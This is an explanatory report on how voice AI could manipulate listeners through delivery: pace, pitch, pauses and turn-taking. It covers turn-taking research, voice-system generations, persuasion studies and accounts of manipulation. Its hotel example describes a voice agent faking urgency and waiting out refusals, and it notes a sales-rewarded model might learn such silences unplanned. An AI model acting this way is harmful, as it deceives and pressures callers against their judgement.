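# Timing, prosody and turn-taking as channels for manipulation by voice AI

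## What a voice carries besides words, and how AI systems came to control it

Voice AI is software that holds spoken conversations with people. Examples include ChatGPT's voice mode and the automated agents that take restaurant bookings by telephone. These systems can influence listeners through what they say, and may also influence them through delivery. Delivery is everything about an utterance except its words, including tone, pace, loudness, pauses and timing.

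Delivery is a concern because it could be used to manipulate people, meaning to influence them by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it (accounts differ on whether the influence must also be hidden). Suppose a sales agent reads out a cancellation fee at twice the speed of everything else, then asks "shall I go ahead?" in a warm voice and waits. Nothing in a transcript would look wrong. But if the customer would have refused after hearing the fee at normal speed, the delivery helped produce the sale. A human agent can do this on only one call at a time, whereas a company with a voice model can write instructions for the delivery once and use them on every call.

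Many studies of whether delivery has that much power measure impressions, such as whether the listener liked or trusted the voice. Fewer measure decisions, such as compliance, which means doing what someone asked and which researchers measure by behaviour, not by stated attitude. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can trust a voice and still refuse what it asks, for example by hanging up.

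### The measurable parts of delivery

| Feature | What it is | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Speech rate | How fast someone talks | Syllables per second, or words per minute |
| Fundamental frequency | The rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch | Hertz (vibrations per second) |
| Pitch variation | How far the fundamental frequency moves during an utterance | Range or standard deviation, in hertz or semitones |
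| Loudness | How strong the voice sounds | Sound level in decibels |
| Voice quality | Whether the voice is breathy, creaky, tense or smooth | Listeners' ratings, or acoustic indices such as the ratio of tone to noise |
| Pause | Silence inside one speaker's turn | Milliseconds |
| Gap | Silence between the end of one speaker's turn and the start of the other's | Milliseconds |
| Overlap | A stretch in which both people speak | Milliseconds, often written as a negative gap |
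| Interruption | Starting to speak before the other has finished, in a way that takes the turn | Number per minute or per call |
| Backchannel | A short sound such as "mhm" that shows listening without taking the turn | Number per minute, or share of all turns |

Linguists call the pitch movement, rhythm, stress and loudness of speech its prosody. A paralinguistic cue is an audible feature of delivery from which a listener draws a conclusion, such as that the speaker is tired or unsure. Turn-taking is how speakers settle who talks when.

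Some of these measures need careful interpretation. Listeners hear differences in pitch as frequency ratios, so researchers often convert hertz to semitones with the formula 12 × log₂(f₂/f₁), where f₁ and f₂ are the two frequencies. A rise from 100 to 150 hertz and a rise from 200 to 300 hertz are both about seven semitones, though the second covers twice as many hertz. Speech rate in words per minute falls whether a speaker stretches the syllables or leaves longer silences, but a listener may interpret the two differently.

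Overlap can also be misread, because both a friendly "yeah" and a rude interruption can produce it. The normal amount of friendly overlap varies by language. In *From text to talk*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) compared a hundred 80-second samples of English conversation with a hundred of Korean. Backchannels made up 8 or 9 per cent of turns in English and 21 per cent in Korean. Of these backchannels, 39 per cent overlapped the other person's speech in English, compared with 73 per cent in Korean. A Korean caller might well think that a voice agent tuned on English speakers isn't listening.

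### The 200-millisecond gap

The timing of turns varies much less across languages than anthropologists had reported. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed how quickly people replied to each other in ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions. Speakers of all ten tended to avoid both overlap and silence, and each language's average reply time was within roughly a quarter of a second of the overall mean.

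That mean was 208 milliseconds, about the length of a syllable. The figures come from answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversation, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review that covers the same data. Japanese speakers were fastest, averaging 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers slowest, at 469. Other summaries of the study give smaller numbers because a minority of slow answers pulls the mean up. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes a passage giving a median across languages of 100 milliseconds and a most common value of zero.

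The usual round figure is still 200 milliseconds, but later work has widened the range in both directions. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld measured 674,223 changes of speaker in 24 languages and found a mean gap of only 59 milliseconds, with 46 per cent of turns starting in slight overlap. They counted every kind of turn, including quick acknowledgements, which may explain part of the difference. *Expanded transition spaces* reports that speakers of Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, took 0.75 seconds on average to answer a question, though the sample was only 62 question-and-answer pairs.

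The gap between one speaker's turn and the next is surprisingly short. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, report that a speaker needs 600 milliseconds or more to prepare a single word, and Meyer (2023), in *Timing in Conversation*, notes that a simple sentence can easily take a second. People must therefore start preparing an answer while the other person is still speaking, and predict when that person will stop.

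Heldner and Edlund, two speech researchers, questioned this because 41 to 45 per cent of the intervals between speakers in their recordings exceeded 200 milliseconds, which might leave time to react to the silence itself. Levinson and Torreira reply that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds just to recognise a silence, since consonants like "p" and "t" contain short silences of their own, and another 350 to choose between two prepared responses. The total is at least 550 milliseconds, but 70 to 82 per cent of responses arrive within 500. Reacting to silence can therefore explain some slow replies, but hardly the typical ones.

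In a study that Meyer describes, Bögels, Magyari and Levinson asked quiz questions in two versions, with the key clue (such as "007") either early or late in the sentence. People answered about 300 milliseconds sooner when the clue came early, so they had evidently started planning before the question ended. Listeners can judge when to give the prepared answer from the sentence's grammar and meaning, and from prosody, such as a drop in pitch or a lengthened final word. Meyer cautions that speakers give such cues inconsistently, and that listeners sometimes delay planning when they expect a long turn.

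Because people expect a reply almost at once, a late one carries information. Levinson and Torreira cite a caller who asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answered himself, "Probably not." A machine that controls its own gaps therefore controls a paralinguistic cue, whether or not its makers intended one. If it also controls its pitch and final syllables, it has some influence over when the other person feels free to speak.

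### Three generations of voice system

For most of their history, voice systems had little control over timing, prosody or turn-taking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) divides the company's products into three generations, which also fit the wider field reasonably well.

The original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models: a speech recogniser that converted audio into text, a language model that generated a reply, and a speech synthesiser that read the reply aloud. Before replying, a system like this has to determine that the speaker has finished, usually with a voice activity detector, a small program that waits for a set length of silence. The delays from these steps add up. The transcript also omits the speaker's tone and pacing, so the language model cannot distinguish a cheerful "fine" from a bitter one.

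In a chain, the language model supplies only the words. The synthesiser works out pitch, rhythm and stress from the text. The developer (the company or programmer who builds a product on these models) picks the synthesiser and the voice. Many synthesisers also let the developer add markup that sets the rate, pitch or volume of a phrase or the length of a pause. The developer also sets the waiting time. For telephone audio, Together AI's *Voice activity detection* suggests 1,000 milliseconds of silence, because callers often pause in mid-sentence. That wait is five times the typical human gap, and the language model starts on its answer only afterwards.

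ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode belongs to the second generation, in which a single model takes in and produces audio. It can detect how the caller sounds, and it generates the pitch, loudness and rhythm of its answer together with the words. Developers can ask for a certain tone or pace in written instructions. They also still largely control the timing, because the model waits for a detector to signal that the caller's turn is over.

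Developers can set when the model takes its turn. In the example in OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, the caller's turn ends after 500 milliseconds of silence. Developers can instead choose a detector that estimates from the caller's words whether the thought is complete and waits longer after a sentence that trails off. An "eagerness" setting of low, medium or high adjusts how long this detector waits, and a separate switch controls whether the caller can interrupt the model. *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection.ServerVad* also lists a timer after which the model speaks unprompted.

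This tuning could not remove a basic trade-off, which Uberti and Malkani (2026) of OpenAI describe in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. A detector that guesses too early that the user has finished speaking cuts them off, while one that guesses too late makes the system slow to respond. When systems of this generation interrupted someone, it was usually by mistake.

The third generation is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI released its version, GPT-Live, in ChatGPT on 8 July 2026. On 10 September, it opened the model to outside developers, with support for telephone calls and a price of five cents a minute for the voice layer (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI counts more than 150 million people a week who talk to ChatGPT, but that includes users of Dictation, which only turns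 speech into text, so the number who hold conversations with GPT-Live must be smaller.

GPT-Live processes incoming sound continuously while it produces its own, with no separate detector in the audio path. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking. When a question needs research or long reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a second model in the background and keeps the conversation going. In earlier systems, a silence before an answer mostly reflected how long the computation took. GPT-Live's voice model can fill some of that time with talk or stay silent.

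Developers control all this with instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide with sample instructions, has them write a "backchannel policy", which sets how often the voice makes small listening sounds, from never to very frequently, and an "interruption policy". One sample, for a fitness coach, calls for roughly eight to twelve of these sounds in half a minute, and for extra warmth when callers notice their own improvement. Another sets up a debate partner that breaks in with an objection as soon as the user's claim is recognisable, without waiting for a pause. A third calls for about half the usual speed, with longer syllables and no long silences. A words-per-minute figure would not distinguish longer syllables from longer silences. Developers can also design a new voice from a written description of its pitch, loudness, rate, age and accent.

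The voice then stays the same for the whole session, but OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains how to add new instructions during a call. A developer could technically have software monitor the transcript for signs of hesitation and tell the model to speak more softly or briskly at that moment. Users also have some control, since they can ask the model to slow down or keep quiet.

In exchange, developers lost the ability to trigger a spoken turn themselves. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells them to remove the code that did so, because the model now decides when to speak. OpenAI warns that instructions cannot precisely control when the model stops speaking. The model may also paraphrase a greeting or skip it, so the company recommends playing a recording where the exact wording matters. Developers also cannot attach their own synthesiser, as they could in a chain, because GPT-Live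 has no text-only output, according to LiveKit's *GPT-Live*.

That last change can also make the effects of voice harder to isolate in experiments. With a chain, an experimenter can keep the same script and change only the voice that reads it. In a model that produces words and sound together, an instruction to be warmer may well change both, so any effect on the listener could come from either.

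OpenAI was not first with the design. The French laboratory Kyutai presented Moshi, a full-duplex speech model, in 2024, and Nvidia released PersonaPlex, a downloadable model built on Moshi, in January 2026, according to the newsletter The Batch's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has built a model that alternates between 200 milliseconds of input and 200 milliseconds of output, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab ships its first model*. The company planned a closed preview first and a wider release later in 2026. An unofficial developer guide, gemini-genai-rs' *Voice & Live Sessions*, calls the connection in Google's Gemini Live full-duplex, but a voice activity detector still manages the turns, so the term describes the connection better than the model.

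These systems are approaching human response speed. Response latency is the time a system takes to begin its reply. VentureBeat's *Is AI leaving the era of "turn-based" chat?* gives benchmark latencies of 0.40 seconds for the Thinking Machines model, 0.57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for GPT-Realtime-2, a turn-based OpenAI model. The fastest takes about twice the human average.

In OpenAI's tests, according to The Batch, human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time after conversations of five to ten minutes. But these ratings record impressions, and the two systems presumably differed in what they said as well as how they said it. The case for concern depends on whether delivery changes what people decide when the words stay exactly the same, and neither this result nor the latency figures can settle that.

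## Why delivery might change a decision, and when that is manipulation

Psychologists and linguists have several explanations for how delivery could change a decision when the words stay the same. They disagree on some practical points, including whether someone with a good argument should talk fast.

### Shortcuts, biased thoughts and the amount of thinking

The most detailed explanation comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. "Elaboration" is their term for careful thinking about a message. People think more carefully when they are able and motivated to, and the same voice can affect them differently depending on how carefully they are thinking.

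Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021), in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*, apply the model to speech. Listeners who are distracted or don't much care use a confident voice as a shortcut, inferring that the claim is probably right because the speaker sounds sure. When listeners think hard, the voice can make their thoughts more favourable, especially if the message is open to interpretation. When nothing else pushes listeners to think a lot or a little, the voice can affect how much they think.

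One of the group's experiments tested the shortcut and the bias together. The researchers digitally raised or lowered a speaker's pitch. They distracted some listeners by having them memorise an eight-digit number, and told them that nobody was likely to read their answers. They put the others in a quiet room and gave them a sense of personal responsibility. Both groups rated the lower voice as more confident. This impression improved the distracted listeners' attitudes to the proposal without making their thoughts about it more positive. Among the attentive listeners, it made the thoughts more positive too. Careful thinking therefore didn't protect listeners' attitudes from the effect of pitch. The researchers didn't test whether pitch changed decisions, since they didn't ask anyone to buy or sign anything.

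Guyer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which attentive listeners did disregard the voice when it was irrelevant. They heard a recording about a course in either public speaking or photography. A low, fast voice made the speaking course more appealing, which is reasonable, since a confident speaker is some evidence that such a course works. The voice didn't change the appeal of the photography course, although listeners still noticed that the speaker sounded confident.

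A confident voice may also make listeners surer of thoughts they already have, which could backfire on a seller whose customer is silently thinking of objections.

The model also implies that attitudes people form with little thought tend to fade sooner and predict behaviour less well. If delivery works as a shortcut, its effect should be strongest straight away. That would suit a company that needs a "yes" during the call, but not one that needs the customer to still want the product a week later.

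One weakness of the model is that almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards, because it allows a confident voice to help, hurt or do nothing. Researchers really test it only when they decide beforehand how hard their listeners will be thinking.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

According to the confidence heuristic, people tend to be confident when they know they are right, so listeners treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues tested this in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) with pairs of people who had to identify a target together, with money at stake. Only one person in each pair had strong information. The results supported the heuristic, but the partners had the same interests, and a caller and a sales agent may not.

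The heuristic works partly because people find it hard to hide doubt. In a trivia experiment that Guyer and colleagues cite, people who gave wrong answers used a rising pitch twice as often as a falling one. Confident speakers also tend to be louder, faster and lower in pitch. A voice model need not follow this pattern, because a developer can request an assured tone for every answer. A caller who relies on the tone would then be using a cue that is only weakly related to knowledge.

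Even with human advisers, the heuristic can mislead. In all three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, college students tended to prefer an overconfident fictional financial adviser to one who was reasonably accurate about the odds.

Sounding overconfident may also be safer for a speaker than making overconfident claims in words. In the experiments in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, once observers learned how well people had performed, they judged those who had overstated their ability in words more harshly than cautious people. But they still preferred people who had shown the same overconfidence nonverbally, unless it was clearly attached to a claim that observers could check. The proposed reason is that speakers can more easily deny what their tone of voice implied than what they said. A company whose voice agent sounds too sure could make the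 same denial.

In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except in high-certainty situations.

### Does fast speech help a strong argument?

Listeners generally hear fast talkers as more confident, so the confidence heuristic predicts that speed makes any argument more persuasive, whether strong or weak. Under the elaboration likelihood model, speech that is too fast to follow could make weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, because listeners can't recognize an argument's strengths or flaws.

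In 1995 the psychologists Smith and Shaffer compared messages at 180 and 220 words per minute. At the faster speed, strong arguments lost some of their advantage over weak ones, as the elaboration model predicts. But fast speech also increased overall agreement when the topic was moderately relevant to the listener, though not when it was highly relevant. That increase looks more like listeners using speed as a shortcut for judging the message.

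Comparing only two speeds can't show whether the effect follows a curve, however. Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages*, pooled six experiments with 3,958 participants and speeds from 113 to 218 words per minute. They edited the recordings so that pitch and intonation stayed the same. Strong arguments had the greatest advantage over weak ones at middling speeds, and the advantage shrank towards either end. In one experiment, it fell noticeably between the speaker's natural speed of 174 words per minute and 202, a speed that many people would consider merely brisk.

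Listeners' difficulty following very fast speech best explained the curve. The speaker's apparent confidence couldn't account for it. These results favour the elaboration model, but not overwhelmingly. The evidence for a curve was modest for such a large sample (p = 0.031), and strong arguments generally remained more persuasive than weak ones. The experiments also measured only attitudes and, in one experiment, intentions such as voting for a university policy.

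Guyer and colleagues suggest a tactic, untested when they wrote, of presenting your own strong points at a moderate pace and rushing through the other side's. Reading out a cancellation fee at double speed is much the same trick.

Accounts of intonation conflict in a similar way. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues propose in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (2024) that a falling pitch at the end of a sentence can make people think more about a message. If so, sounding sure should help a speaker with strong arguments but make the flaws in weak arguments easier to notice, whereas the confidence heuristic predicts a benefit in both cases.

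### Timing, matching and talking to machines

These explanations mostly concern how speech sounds. Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, is more useful for timing. Its practitioners noticed that people usually accept an invitation quickly and refuse it slowly, often with a "well" and an excuse. Listeners therefore hear a delayed answer as reluctance. The person who asked may respond to the delay by improving the offer, or by answering for the other person, as the caller did when he followed two seconds of silence with "Probably not." The same reasoning suggests that silence after a refusal can imply that the refusal wasn't good enough. The person who refused may then give reasons, which a seller can argue with.

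Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began developing in the 1970s, describes how speakers adjust to each other. People often move towards the pace, loudness or accent of someone whose approval they want, and listeners tend to like them for it. The theory predicts that a slow-talking caller should respond best to a slow-talking agent, whereas the confidence heuristic predicts a better response to a fast one. Matching can go wrong if it sounds like mockery or talking down, as when some people speak exaggeratedly slowly to the elderly.

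All of these ideas come from conversations between people. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people also apply social rules to machines, mostly out of habit. In one experiment, people who had used a tutoring program rated it more favorably when they gave their ratings on the same computer than when they used a different one. They behaved as though they were being polite to the computer, even though they knew it had no feelings.

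Whether people respond socially to an AI's delivery depends on how they explain what they hear. Guyer and colleagues point out that a high voice is unlikely to suggest a lack of confidence if the speaker has just inhaled helium. Similarly, a caller who thinks of an AI's pitch as a product setting might disregard it, and might blame a long silence on a slow server. Nass's work suggests that callers will react socially anyway. Experiments with voices that callers know to be artificial are needed to decide between these opposite predictions.

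### Three accounts of manipulation

All of these mechanisms can operate in an honest conversation. Proof that delivery changed a decision would therefore not be proof of manipulation. For that, one needs an account of what manipulation is, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. (Legal definitions differ again.)

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. The target either doesn't notice the influence or misunderstands it because the manipulator has undermined an assumption that is usually safe. An influence can be open even if the target doesn't know the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess who put it there and roughly why. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden.

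Another approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) argues that a strict version of this definition would cover hardly any real tactics, because few are powerful enough to prevent all deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. A looser version that covers every non-rational influence would include wearing smart clothes to a job interview.

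The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A guilt trip is manipulative on this account because it is meant to make someone feel guiltier than the situation warrants.

Susser and colleagues object that people can manipulate someone into a better decision. They imagine a martini lover who worries about gaining weight and agrees that a planned evening of drinking is a bad idea. The drinker's friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, without revealing why, and the drinker stays sober. Susser and colleagues argue that the friends manipulated the drinker, even though the decision improved. Other friends who openly wave martinis about are only tempting the drinker,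 because the drinker knows what they are doing and can resist.

Critics of the hidden-influence account reply that nagging and peer pressure are obvious and still seem manipulative. Knowing that someone is trying to persuade you also may not stop the attempt from working. Scientific American reports that in an experiment by Van Zant and Berger, vocal cues influenced even listeners who knew the speaker's agenda.

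### The same words in three deliveries

Suppose a hotel uses a voice agent to take bookings. The agent greets a caller in a warm voice with "Good morning, how can I help?" When the caller hesitates over a room, the agent says, "There are two left at this price. Shall I book one?" The statement is true, but the agent speaks as though the rooms will be gone in minutes, when nobody else is looking at them. The caller says, "No, thank you." The agent waits three seconds before saying, "All right. Is there anything else?"

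| Is it manipulation? | Warm greeting | False note of urgency | Silence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not if callers expect it | Yes | If callers mistake the reason for it |
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason, loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trying to induce a faulty mental state | Usually not | Yes | If it aims at undue guilt or doubt |

Callers know that hotels want to sound friendly, so nothing is hidden in an ordinary warm greeting. But if the agent used extra warmth only with callers who sounded lonely, because they were easier to sell to, few of them would guess the reason. On Noggle's account, what the hotel is trying to make callers feel or believe also matters. A pleasant mood suits a pleasant exchange, but callers would be wrong to believe that the agent is fond of them.

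False urgency is the clearest case. The caller reasonably takes the hurried voice as evidence that the rooms are about to go, and ends up with a false belief and needless anxiety. The influence is also hidden, because the caller can hear the hurry but not that someone added it for effect. The strict version of bypassing reason misses this case, since the caller does reason sensibly, but from a false cue. That is a good reason not to define manipulation that way. An auditor could check for false urgency relatively easily by comparing the urgency in the voice with the hotel's booking records.

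The silence is harder to judge because callers will notice it. Many have used slow voice systems, so they may assume the agent is still processing what they said. But a full-duplex model can stay silent when it has nothing to compute, and a company that relied on this mistaken assumption would be hiding its influence.

Other callers may recognise an old sales technique. If they give in anyway, Susser and colleagues would attribute that to bad reasons rather than manipulation. Some philosophers disagree because they count pressure short of coercion as manipulation even when it is open, and an uncomfortable silence could qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Noggle's 2025 account, which treats manipulation as causing a mistake. In cases of pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement, as when a caller books a room while still thinking it a bad idea.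 On that view, the silence can be manipulative even if the caller's beliefs are all true.

### "No voice is neutral"

A developer could object that influence is unavoidable, because every voice has some pitch and pace and every reply comes after some delay. Even a flat voice makes an impression, often a poor one. On this view, a company shouldn't be blamed for choosing the kind of influence that works.

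Defenders of nudges (small changes to how people encounter a choice) make a similar argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into people. He uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. This bump isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, a hotel has to read its cancellation terms at some speed, but it can choose the speed at which callers understand them best or the speed at which the fewest callers object.

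The developer could also point out that human salespeople charm customers, hurry them and wait out their refusals. Not all of this is wrong. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because much of it smooths everyday social life, but Cohen's definition is unusually broad and includes putting an insecure person at ease. If a human agent shouldn't fake urgency, a machine shouldn't either. It is harder to say whether a practice that people tolerate in a salesperson becomes worse when a company automates it. The relevant differences are scale, adaptation and optimisation for an outcome.

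Small effects become worthwhile at scale. If a certain delivery changed one decision in 200, a human seller would hardly notice, but over ten million calls it would change 50,000 decisions. Automated persuasion still costs money. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate of $48 to $75 for each voter that AI persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Much of the expense is in reaching people.

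Adaptation matters because it allows a tactic to target a particular person's weakness. Susser and colleagues don't consider such targeting necessary for manipulation, but they think it makes manipulation more effective and more worrying. Good salespeople also adapt. In a trial of text chatbots that Simon describes, with more than 42,000 participants in the UK, tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics added little. But the trial tailored only words, and to fairly stable traits, so it couldn't test the effect of responding to a hesitation within a second, as a voice agent could.

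In the same trial, training models to be persuasive made more difference than using larger ones. Prompting them to pack in facts also made them more persuasive. This may be mildly reassuring about delivery, since the models persuaded people without a voice. But it also suggests that optimising models for persuasion works, and a company could optimise pace and pauses as well as words.

A voice agent can reveal the effect of a small change in delivery much sooner than a person could, because it handles more calls. Suppose a slower pace raises the share of callers who accept an offer from 10 to 10.5 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference takes about 58,000 calls at each pace. A person making fifty calls a day, 250 days a year, would need more than nine years to make them, while a company whose agent handles 20,000 calls a day could do so in six days.

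Optimisation also complicates blame. If a company rewards a model for completed sales, the model might learn to hold a silence after refusals without anyone having planned it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intention, so on their account this might not be manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead describes manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which you influence people without caring whether your method shows them any reason to do what you want. That fits a company that rewards sales and never listens to how its agent makes them. If the company does listen, notices the silences and keeps them because they sell rooms, it can hardly claim that they are unintended.

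## Laboratory experiments on a speaker's tone and pace

Psychologists have mostly tested delivery with recordings. They make several versions of a short speech, play each listener one randomly chosen version, and ask what the listener thinks of the speaker and the proposal. If the words are the same in every version, any difference between the groups' answers must come from the delivery or from chance.

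### Fast talkers, 1976 to 1995

Early work suggested that talking faster makes a speaker more persuasive. PsyBlog's *Speaking Faster Can Make You More Persuasive* describes a 1976 experiment in which Norman Miller, Geoffrey Maruyama, Rex Beaber and Keith Valone tried to convince people that caffeine was bad for them. The speech was more persuasive at 195 words per minute than at 102, and listeners also found the faster speaker more credible.

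That comparison leaves out the speeds at which people usually talk. The woman whose voice Guyer and colleagues used in their 2024 experiments naturally spoke at 174 words per minute. When they slowed her speech to 113, listeners rated her confidence at less than 3 out of 7. Miller's result may therefore show that very slow speech puts people off, rather than that speaking faster than usual helps. Miller's speakers also produced the two speeds themselves, and people who speed up may get louder or change pitch without meaning to, so speed might not have been the only difference.

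In 1979, William Apple, Lynn Streeter and Robert Krauss electronically altered recordings of men answering interview questions. They raised or lowered the pitch by 20 per cent and stretched or compressed the speech by 30 per cent. Listeners judged the high-pitched speakers less truthful and more nervous, and the slow ones less truthful and less persuasive. The effects depended partly on which question the man was answering. The study measured only impressions of the speaker, although later researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that speaking faster persuades people.

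In 1986, Moore, Hausknecht and Thamodaran used compression to speed up recorded messages. Strong arguments became less persuasive and weak ones became more persuasive, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

Smith and Shaffer found a similar split in 1991, this time between welcome and unwelcome messages. They gave American students a speech for or against keeping the legal drinking age at 21, at a slow, medium or fast pace. According to the summary in *How To Speak Persuasively*, students who heard the unwelcome case for keeping the limit were most persuaded by fast speech and least by slow speech. The order was reversed for the welcome case against it. Fast speech makes it harder for students who disagree to think of objections, and for those who agree to think of further reasons.

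This limits the 1976 result considerably. Fast delivery might help a company announcing a price rise but hurt one selling something the customer already wants. Smith and Shaffer found another limit in a 1995 experiment, where faster speech increased overall agreement only when the topic was moderately relevant to the listener.

Some experiments found no general advantage for fast talkers. Guyer and colleagues list three: Wheeless (1971), Gunderson and Hopper (1976), and Woodall and Burgoon (1983). In other studies, listeners rated fast talkers as more condescending, or as less polite and kind. A 2019 meta-analysis by Kim, Allen and Preiss treated the relation between speed and persuasiveness as a curve, which would help explain why studies that compared only two speeds disagreed.

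### Sounding confident without changing minds

In 2024, Guyer and colleagues pooled six experiments covering seven speaking speeds. Strong arguments had their greatest advantage over weak ones at intermediate speeds. Two of the experiments also show that listeners' impressions of the speaker can be only loosely connected to their attitudes.

In the first experiment, 332 Canadian undergraduates heard a woman recommend a scheme that would cut tuition fees for students who worked part-time for their university. The researchers gave her either strong or weak arguments and edited her speech to one of four speeds.

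| Words per minute | Speaker's confidence (1–7) | Variation in attitudes explained by argument strength |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 2.95 | 3% |
| 148 | 4.70 | 15% |
| 192 | 5.89 | 10% |
| 197 | 5.39 | 6% |

Speaking speed explained about half of the variation in ratings of how confident the speaker sounded. Faster speech also made attitudes to the scheme more favourable overall, by roughly one point on a seven-point scale between the slowest and fastest versions.

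The versions in the last two rows of the table differed by only five words per minute, yet the speaker's apparent confidence fell by half a point and the effect of argument strength shrank by almost half. It is hard to believe that so small a change in speed caused both drops. A flaw in the edited recording seems at least as likely, so the downward part of the curve needs support from the other experiments.

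The second experiment used 307 students at a Spanish university and speeds of 113, 174 and 202 words per minute. Strong arguments lost part of their advantage at the fastest speed. The speaker again sounded more confident when she spoke faster, up to a point. But this time speed had no reliable overall effect on students' attitudes (p = 0.165) or on whether they said they would vote for the scheme, write an essay in favour of it or tell classmates about it (p = 0.095).

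The effect of speed on thinking was consistent with the curve, but the researchers had predicted a straight-line effect in their preregistration, the plan they published before collecting data. The students' intentions showed no reliable curve.

The study is also weaker evidence about other languages than its Spanish sample suggests, because the recordings were in English. The researchers excluded students whose English was poor, but many of the rest were probably listening in a second language, which could make fast speech harder to follow than it would be for native speakers.

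Guyer and colleagues add that fast speech may not always suggest confidence. Its effects might reverse if listeners took it as a sign of anxiety or of an attempt to hide something. For example, a customer who hears an agent rush through a cancellation fee could well become suspicious.

### Intonation and pitch

Intonation, like speed, can make a speaker sound confident. In *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch*, Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston (2019) varied both in an experiment with 394 people. Participants heard a recorded passage about the benefits of a phosphate-based laundry detergent, in a fast or slow voice whose pitch either fell or rose at the ends of sentences. The researchers also encouraged some participants to think hard about the message and made it difficult for others to do so.

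Fast speech and falling endings both made the speaker sound more confident, which made attitudes more favourable among both attentive and less attentive listeners. As in the pitch experiment described earlier, the impression of confidence made attentive listeners' thoughts more positive and gave the others a shortcut for forming an opinion. Speed, intonation and pitch therefore all appear to have influenced attitudes by changing how confident the speaker sounded.

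Evidence about intonation is less consistent when argument strength also varies. Guyer's doctoral thesis, *Investigating Multiple Roles of Vocal Confidence in Persuasion* (2016), tested a wider range of intonation with strong and weak arguments. Editing the recordings only partly succeeded in changing what listeners heard, and the results did not support the predicted mechanism.

Vaughan-Johnston et al. later found in three experiments that falling pitch at the ends of sentences increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, as their account of intonation predicts. In one experiment, 277 people recruited through a university in Madrid heard a man argue for a tax on junk food. The researchers edited 12 of the 22 sentences so that the pitch either fell or rose at the end. They hadn't preregistered any of the three experiments, and the earlier thesis experiment had failed, so the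 finding needs an independent replication.

### Speakers who tried to persuade by voice alone

Experimenters who edit one feature of a voice at a time decide what counts as fast or high. Someone who is really trying to persuade may do something else or change several features at once, so Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, let speakers choose how to use their voices.

In the first experiment, 24 people at an American university read a favourable review of a television aloud twice in soundproof rooms, once normally and once while trying to persuade a future listener to buy it. They could use their voices however they liked but couldn't change the words. Persuading the listener would enter them in a raffle for a $50 gift card.

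Van Zant and Berger then recruited 713 listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and played each of them one recording. Three more listening experiments followed.

| Experiment | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 713 | Attitude to a television (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.17 | d = 0.15 |
| 2 | 1,104 | Attitude to a television (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.98 | d = 0.18 |
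| 3 | 1,086 | Attitude to a short task (1–7) | 4.51 | 4.86 | d = 0.28 |
| 4B | 1,313 | Chose the recommended task | 76% | 81% | Odds ratio 1.40 |

The d in the table is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. It averaged 0.21 across the first three experiments, which is small. If you picked one listener from each group at random, the one who had heard the persuasive reading would have the more favourable attitude about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if delivery made no difference. Changing the form of a message, such as presenting one side of an argument or both, typically has an effect of about this size.

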